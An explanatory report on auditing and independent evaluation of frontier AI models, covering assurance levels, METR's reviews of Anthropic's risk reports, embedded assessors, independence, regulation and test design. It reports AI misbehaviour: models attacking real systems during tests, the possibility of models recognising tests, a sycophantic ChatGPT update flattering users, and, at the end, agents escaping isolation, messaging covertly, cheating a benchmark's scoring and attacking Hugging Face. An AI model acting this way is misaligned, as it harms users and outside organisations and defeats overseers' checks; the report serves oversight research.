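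Auditors examining the model might check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it behaves in use, or whether a filter reliably blocks harmful answers. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. The findings also go out of date fastest, since new jailbreaks and new versions of the model keep appearing. Auditors examining the surrounding systems might check whether logs record what matters, whether staff respond to alarms, and who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Those examining governance might check who can overrule a safety committee and whether warnings reach the board.

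Governance audits are less subject to the treadmill effect because company rules change more slowly than models, so the findings stay useful for longer. But a company with excellent committees may still have a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues recommend combining audits at different levels so that one can catch problems another misses.

The company also has to decide who does the audit. Its own staff can examine secret material with the least risk of a leak, but the people they audit may be their colleagues or future bosses. An outside firm is more independent, but hiring one means more people know the secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an audit chief inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The chief could give different people different levels of access, have them read sensitive records in a secure room, or limit how long they can see the records.

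Audits also need to happen often enough to keep up with new models. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so three major models could come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would keep up better, but would take time from the staff who build the models and run the safety tests. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was auditing developers' governance and company-wide controls. Outside testers mostly examined particular abilities or safeguards.

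### How much an outside audit can promise

If two auditors reach the same conclusion, readers should trust the one who searched the company's servers more than the one who read documents the company chose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The level depends mainly on how much auditors can see for themselves rather than take on trust.

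| Level | What auditors can examine and conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
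| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels and when the audit covers more. Brundage and colleagues list access to the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors cannot examine a model that nobody has mentioned, and an unexplained block of computing time in the company's records might be the only sign that it exists.

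They also want auditors to look at the whole company, since a model can do harm without reaching the public, for example if staff give it too much access or a thief steals its weights. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Using the law and industry best practice partly addresses the problem of weakened policies, because the company did not write those standards.

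An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model, software or settings. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when a key condition is no longer met. They propose periodic deep checks of slow-changing things such as safety culture, reviews of major changes as they happen, and software to monitor the fastest-changing parts.

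Few auditors can yet do all of this. The two highest levels need new technical methods, such as AI tools that summarise records too sensitive for an auditor to read. Even at the lower levels, high-quality audits need more trained people than the field has. Brundage and colleagues worry that rapid growth could turn audits into box-ticking.

### METR examines one claim

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows what an outsider can conclude from a company's own account, in this case a 186-page risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August. The review concerned Anthropic's claim that its models posed a "low" risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as work inside an organisation where a model could tamper with systems or decisions. In February the company had rated this risk "very low". It raised the rating because its models had attacked real outside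 systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

The assessment covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, and focused on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable model that the company had not released. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. A review that waited for Model 2's public release would have missed this internal use, which made up most of the model's work.

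In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. It claimed that its models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that any misalignment it already knew about would probably do little harm. It thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour generally, and it expected little harm from any it had missed that appeared only in certain situations. Two claims concerned whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model was misaligned. The other two were that Anthropic had considered enough routes to disaster, and that there was little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

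Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden misalignment that affected it generally. That part of its case therefore depended heavily on the claim that such misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic supported the claim with its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models through deliberately bad training, the details of how it had trained the new models, and tests of their alignment.

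Four arguments are much stronger than one only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each argument rests on a piece of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the four pieces are independent, they multiply the odds that the model is sound by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a misaligned model could produce all four by recognising tests and behaving well in them, the odds might only slightly more than double. Anthropic listed this possibility among the limitations of its case. It also acknowledged that models might be better at acting covertly than it believed, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grew.

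*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's response to that section. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They did not work inside the company or run their own tests for the review, which they described as relatively lightweight.

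The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

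Someone who read only the verdict could miss how quickly it might expire. To see why, write the risk roughly as

*m* × *c* × (1 − *s*),

where *m* is the chance that the model is misaligned, *c* is the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and *s* is the chance that safeguards would stop it. Suppose *m* is 10%, *c* is 1% and *s* is 60%. The risk is then 0.04%. If the next model is much more capable, and *c* rises to 50% while nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree that today's risk is low and disagree about whether it will stay low. If the reassurance comes from *m* and *s*, it may survive the next improvement in capability. If it comes from *c*, it will not.

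Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic did neither, and that its feedback led to small changes but did not alter any conclusion. The review came out five days after Anthropic announced much closer access for METR, but METR had agreed to do the review before the announcement, on the old terms.

### Working inside the company

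Outside testers have usually tested a saved version of a model through an API, shortly before its release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this testing comes too late and covers too little. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks, and testers using an API cannot see what permissions it had, whether anyone monitored it or what happened when an alarm went off. Recent failures, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened inside developers' systems before outsiders had properly examined them.

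Embedded assessors can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. They can follow up an odd result by asking the engineer who built the system, and use sensitive tools without taking them off the premises. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to start with three subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models stay aligned throughout their development. An assessor might give an agent a harmful task, check whether the monitor flags it, and find out whether anyone reads the alert.

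The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

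For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also tried comparing companies by assessing the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a comparison can show whether a weakness is common to the industry, which a developer's own reviewers cannot know.

Anthropic announced a larger arrangement on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use its internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators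 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced in mid-November, spreads the work among the four organisations named earlier. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An agreed scope helps assessors prepare and protects unrelated secrets. But it may also stop them from following a problem into another part of the company, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons for placing them inside it.

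Charnock and colleagues recommend going further than either company's first trial, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. Assessors would get any extra information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. They think the worst of these should eventually go to a government agency if nobody else has dealt with them.

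Preparing evidence for an outsider can itself uncover problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed and that METR had not yet examined. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

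### More access, but more secrets

Closer access gives assessors better evidence, but the public can end up seeing less of it. Three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic in late 2026 show this tradeoff.

| Date and subject | METR's evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 to do AI research, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview and a few tests over 10 business days | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
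| 20 October: risk from misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| 5 November: how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR (2026) called its September work on Mythos 5.1 preliminary. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. In ten days of access, it could see what the model did in those tests, but that is a short time to learn how a company uses a model.

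In November, METR was able to do a much more thorough review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress, but was not very confident about this.

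Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

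Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors, and publishing them could make the race more dangerous. But the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might disagree. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions, so that a company cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR's statement follows the second recommendation. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

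### Can invited assessors be independent?

Critics doubt that an organisation can act as a check on a company that chose it and can ask it to leave. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

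The objection is also about METR's funding. METR does not take cash from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes this is unproven.

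Another problem is that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner. Gyges thinks METR's staff know this and may be careful not to upset Anthropic.

METR's published work is some evidence against the fear that it will simply approve what it sees. It said it would probably have rejected one of Anthropic's conclusions based on the company's evidence, criticised the case for another, and suggested that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. Two of these criticisms came before the new access began or on terms that predated it, and one came with high access. Since Gyges wrote, Anthropic has also given up its veto, which removes the most obvious way to suppress a bad result. None of this shows what METR might have left out, and in each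 case it still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and that they need enough expertise to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong. This limits the choice of evaluators, because many people with that knowledge have worked at an AI company or know people who do. An accounting firm with no such ties might be more independent but notice much less. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly thinks that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

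Some conflicts of interest are easier to reduce than others. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. They also want alternatives to audits paid for by the audited company, and a body that inspects auditors and can take away their accreditation. Organisations could ease the staff shortage by working together. Disclosure and standard contracts don't limit Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, which only a law or an enforceable agreement could remove.

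### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and existing laws have different requirements. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring an outside check of the model itself. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators carry out model evaluations. They also commit to making someone responsible for checking that their risk management works and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that an internal audit department could do this second job, since the Code lets companies decide who does it.

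Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit whether they are complying with the law. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer could release several models between audits. An audit could help to show that the company did what it promised before each release, but it does not replace examining a particular model.

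California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish how they manage risk, as CIO Dive reported. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Outsiders can compare a company's behaviour with the promises in its published framework, but most of the relevant behaviour takes place in private.

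Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Who evaluates a model, and most of what that evaluator may see and publish, still depends on agreements such as those Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026.

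## What expertise, time and definitions of risk do these checks need?

Even assessors with full access to a company need the expertise to interpret what they find, enough time to look, and a clear definition of failure. Testers who lack skill or time tend to miss dangers, which makes a model look safer than it is. Testers without a clear definition of the risk can overestimate or underestimate it.

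### Experts on the harm, the model and the people affected

A tester with no training in chemistry who asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas may report a confident but wrong answer as dangerous, and may miss the one correct step that beginners usually get wrong. Answers about biological and radiological weapons pose the same problem. Answers about nuclear weapons are even harder to assess because governments keep much of the design information secret. Often only someone with a security clearance can tell whether an answer is right, and secrecy laws may stop that person from explaining their judgment to the developer.

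Developers often use such specialists as judges. For example, Google asked experts whether two Gemini products could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). This can show whether the answers are correct, but not whether a beginner could act on them. Specialists also differ widely in how they rate the danger AI poses to biosecurity, according to a report by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the same paper cites. Expert verdicts are therefore more useful if the developer also reports how much the experts agreed.

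An expert on viruses may not know how to get the best performance out of a language model, a skill called elicitation. It can involve giving the model better tools, breaking a task into steps or training the model further on examples (fine-tuning). Testers who can't do these things may record a low score for a capable model. When the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it could not fine-tune the model. It also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes OpenAI's own account of these limits and adds that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything.

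Testers also need to know about the people a system will affect. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology says campaigners who asked why the law left out disability were told it would be too hard to measure. A hiring tool could pass its audit while unfairly rejecting disabled applicants. Someone with a speech impairment might have thought to check how the software scores a recorded interview.

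Givens suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups at a June 2024 workshop, the proceedings of which were published as the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Kenneth Holstein, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that developers who consult frontline workers and community members rarely give them a real say in how to measure success. He said that developers also often leave out experts in the relevant field, which leads to misleading evaluations.

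Different checks need different combinations of these skills. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has had outsiders run independent evaluations, review its methods, and try its models on real tasks from their own fields. An independent evaluator has to be good at elicitation, while someone reviewing methods needs to understand statistics and test design. A virologist trying a model on laboratory problems may know little about any of these.

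### Too few evaluators

METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 but still can't hire as many people as it wants. Its founder, Beth Barnes, would like a team many times larger and says METR could raise the money. In an interview with Business Insider, summarised in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), she said the limit was the supply of talent.

An evaluator also needs the right mix of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team must cover every role on the development team. He told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a team cannot audit work that none of its members understand. The audit team can still be much smaller than the developer's.

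For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on AI and its risks. Several doubted that outside evaluation firms had enough expertise, particularly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some thought that governments might lack the necessary knowledge of AI.

New laws could greatly increase the demand for evaluators. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November 2026 would require annual compliance audits, plus independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If such a law covered five developers and each evaluation took ten people two months, the 15 evaluations a year would need 25 people working full time, not counting the annual audits. METR, which has a staff of about 35, could not supply that many without giving up most of its other work.

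The expertise needed also depends on the type of audit. Illinois's law asks auditors to compare a company's conduct with its own promises. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also have them judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough, which requires much more technical knowledge. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that two members of Congress are planning a separate bill under which the government would do some of the work while independent organisations grow. That would help only if the government could hire people with the right skills, and most American supporters of independent auditing expect it to struggle with bureaucracy, staffing and funding.

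### Days to test, months to measure

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes got days with a model instead of weeks. They also often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached their usage limit. Large tests need so much computing power that some are becoming too expensive to run.

The time that testers get is often much shorter than the time a thorough assessment needs.

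| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Testing before release, according to some outside testers in July 2026 | Days in some cases, instead of weeks |
| METR's preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days |
| An attack on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents | 3 weeks |
| An audit at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1 | A few weeks |
| An audit at AAL-2 | Months |
| A large study of how much a model helps people do harm | Often months |
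| An audit at AAL-3 | Years |

The figures for audits come from *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, which summarizes the scheme that Brundage and colleagues proposed. A test lasting a few days would be too short for even the scheme's lowest level. An audit at AAL-3 would take so long that several generations of models would come out before it ended.

A short exercise can still be useful if it has a narrow target. In the three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in October 2026.

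A limit on how much testers can use a model can weaken their results even if they know exactly what to do. Suppose each run of a test takes three hours and the developer allows ten runs at a time. Testers could complete 80 runs a day, or 800 in ten days. If no run ended in failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.4% by the rule of three. In two days, they could complete only 160 runs, and the bound would be about 1.9%. In practice the bound would be higher, because setting up the test would take some of those two days.

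Some tests also need expensive materials. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told Canal that its model could simply search for new flaws on the open internet, which would put other people's systems at risk.

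Developers can reduce some of these costs by giving testers free use of their models, as several do for METR. But the amount of testing then depends on how much free use the developer chooses to give. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers face short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because companies give access voluntarily and testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

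More documents may not help an evaluator who is short of time. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer may be able to explain in ten minutes why a log has a gap, but only if the auditor has time to find the gap and the engineer has time to answer.

### Turning a worry into a test

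Testers can't measure how often a chatbot "gives dangerous medical advice" until someone defines it. An answer might be dangerous because it is false, because it leaves something out, or because a frightened reader would misunderstand it. The table shows one way to turn this concern into a test, using volunteers who read a description of symptoms and play the patient.

| Decision | Choice in this example |
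|---|---|
| User | An adult with no medical training who has symptoms of a heart attack |
| Setting | A public chatbot, used at home with nobody else to ask |
| Forbidden behaviour | Failing to tell the user to get emergency help at once |
| Grading rule | Two doctors read each conversation separately, and a third settles any disagreement |
| Comparison | Similar volunteers with the same symptoms, using ordinary web search |
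| Threshold | The forbidden behaviour occurs in no more than 1% of conversations |
| Consequence | If the chatbot fails, the developer delays the release until it has fixed the problem and the chatbot has passed a test with new cases |

Each choice affects the result. If the user were a nurse, the chatbot could use technical language without confusing them. If the setting were a hospital, a doctor might catch a bad answer. If failing the test had no consequence, the developer could release the chatbot anyway.

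The grading rule needs the most medical knowledge. Doctors have to agree in advance whether "see a doctor soon" counts as telling someone to get emergency help.

### The same answers can pass or fail

Suppose 200 volunteers use the chatbot and another 200 use web search. The chatbot tells 188 people to get emergency help but doesn't tell the other 12. Some people ignore good advice, so 20 of the chatbot users decide to wait, compared with 30 of the web search users.

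The chatbot fails the test above because 6% of its conversations contain the forbidden behaviour. But the developer could reasonably have based the threshold on people's decisions instead. By that measure, the chatbot seems to leave people better off, since 10% of the chatbot group choose to wait, compared with 15% of the search group.

Now suppose that 20 of the volunteers in the chatbot group were writing in their second language, and eight of them got bad answers, out of 12 bad answers in total. That is 40% of these people, compared with about 2% of the others. At the National Academies workshop, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face recommended measuring performance separately for different groups, because an overall average can hide a difference like this.

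| Definition of failure | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does not tell the user to get emergency help | 6% | 1% | Fail |
| More people wait than with web search | 10%, against 15% with search | 2 percentage points more than with search | Pass |
| The chatbot does not tell users in any one language group to get emergency help | 40% in the worst group | 10% | Fail |

All three definitions are defensible, so a company that chose among them after seeing the results could pick the one under which its chatbot passed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before collecting data. They want national AI safety institutes to keep the plans in a secure registry and review the methods, since some plans would reveal how to do harm.

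The pass in the second row also depends on the number of volunteers. With 200 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points fewer people waiting with the chatbot to 1.5 points more, which is within the two-point limit. With only 40 in each group and the same percentages, the chatbot could plausibly increase the share who wait by nine points. A study that small might report "no significant difference" and lead readers to think the chatbot was safe. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to show that any effect falls within limits set in advance.

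### What could people do without the model?

Web search can also serve as a baseline for dangerous abilities. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Criminals wrote such emails long before chatbots existed, so he suggested that evaluators might measure how much more efficient a model makes the criminals.

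Red-teaming reports rarely include this comparison, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. An exercise usually ends once the model produces something harmful, without testing whether a person could use it or could have found it elsewhere. Leaving out the comparison can exaggerate the danger if the same information is easy to find online. It can also hide a danger, because a model that refuses every obvious request might still correct the mistakes of someone who asks it a series of harmless-looking questions.

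Measuring what a model adds, often called its uplift, takes at least three groups of tests. People attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, the model attempts it alone, and other people attempt it with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues define the uplift ratio as

*U* = *P*(people with the model) / *P*(people without it),

where *P* is performance on the task, for example the share of attempts that succeed. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, *U* is 4. The tests of the model alone help to explain why. If it also succeeds 40% of the time by itself, people may simply be passing on its answers. If it succeeds only 15% of the time, the combination is much better than either alone.

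The ratio makes different tasks easier to compare, but it can mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, although the second produces 100 times as many extra successes. If 30% of people can already do the task, the ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however much the model helps. If nobody succeeds without the model, any success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model gives people a new ability, and would examine it closely, but in a small study it could also come from one lucky participant. Evaluators should report both success rates along with the ratio.

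Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. Performance on a safe task may not predict performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance on the safe task predicts results on other, similar tasks. For example, researchers could require it to explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results. This is a modest standard, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

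They also want larger studies than usual, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their example is a study with a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, which would miss an effect of that size one time in 20. A study with the more common 80% chance would miss it one time in five. Existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had problems such as too few participants and missing comparison groups.

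Large studies often take more time than evaluators have. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier studies to work out how uplift changes as models' scores on standard benchmarks rise. Evaluators could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose estimate crosses a limit. But few good studies exist so far, and an estimate based on a handful of older models could easily be wrong about a new one.

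### How much help is too much?

Developers cannot use a measured uplift to decide whether to release a model until someone sets a threshold. They have often described their thresholds in general terms. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to beginners creating biological threats, and Anthropic on whether a model could "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Google promised to track help with "high impact cyber attacks".

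Two careful teams could read "significantly help" differently. If one set the limit at twice as many successes and the other at five times as many, a model that tripled successes would cross only the first limit. The companies also use different tasks and scoring methods, which makes it hard to tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's.

A regulator or standards body could set common limits. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that thresholds set by a third party would effectively reduce the risk. A company whose model crossed a threshold would have to stop developing or deploying it immediately. The experts were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Only 8% worked in industry, and only a quarter of those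 invited completed the survey, so the survey is weak evidence of how well such thresholds would work in practice.

### Defined tests and open exploration

Even more of the surveyed experts supported audits, with between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreeing that third-party audits before release would be effective. Some experts suggested in comments that audits would be most useful for specific, well-defined risks, such as bias or chemical and biological weapons, and less useful for complex or long-term ones. But several experts doubted the evaluators' expertise most on weapons, where a clear definition does not help much if few people can apply it.

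Bias is less clearly a well-defined risk. Some of the experts surveyed thought auditors might struggle to identify it, and New York's hiring audits are precise only because the law lists which groups to compare. At the workshop, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the choice of measurement affects what people count as a risk, how serious they think it is, and how they judge attempts to reduce it.

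A precise definition of risk can therefore narrow what testers look for. The heart attack test would not reveal that the chatbot tells parents the wrong dose of medicine for a child. It might even make that error harder to notice, if the developer assigned its best doctors to grade heart attack cases and then announced that the chatbot had passed a medical safety test.

Testers can reduce this problem by exploring freely alongside their defined tests. Holstein recommends alternating between the two. Interviews and observation can show researchers what to measure, and researchers can then use larger tests to check whether a problem a few people described is common. For example, a pharmacist trying out the chatbot might notice one wrong dose. Testers could then write several hundred questions about children's medicines, agree on a grading rule and measure how often the chatbot gets the dose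 wrong.

Defined tests and open-ended exploration need the same scarce experts and the same few days of access. A team that spends all its time on defined tests can give precise failure rates for the risks it expected, but may learn almost nothing about any others. If it spends all its time exploring, it may find a serious problem but not know how common it is.

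## Why do checks before release miss new kinds of failure?

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's tests, although some of the company's expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI trusted the tests and released the update, but had to withdraw it within days because it flattered users. In 2026, models attacked real organisations while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, were testing them. These organisations had more expertise and access than almost any other testers, but either their tests were not suited to detecting the failures or the testers did not recognise what the tests had found.

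### An update that passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering them, it agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked helpful on their own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

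Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. Safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, did not stop the release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some experts who spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone and style than about flattery.

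The A/B test was a poor way to detect flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them. The model would have scored well whether it had become more helpful or more flattering.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. But none of the tests required for release measured it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI had not focused its testing on that use.

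The company then had to choose between good test results and a few experts' impressions. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". After two days of watching how people used the new version, it changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

### An attack that began during training

Testing before release usually covers models that a company plans to sell. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

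OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an AI agent to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

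About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a service they all used to install software. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and expected a grader to reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

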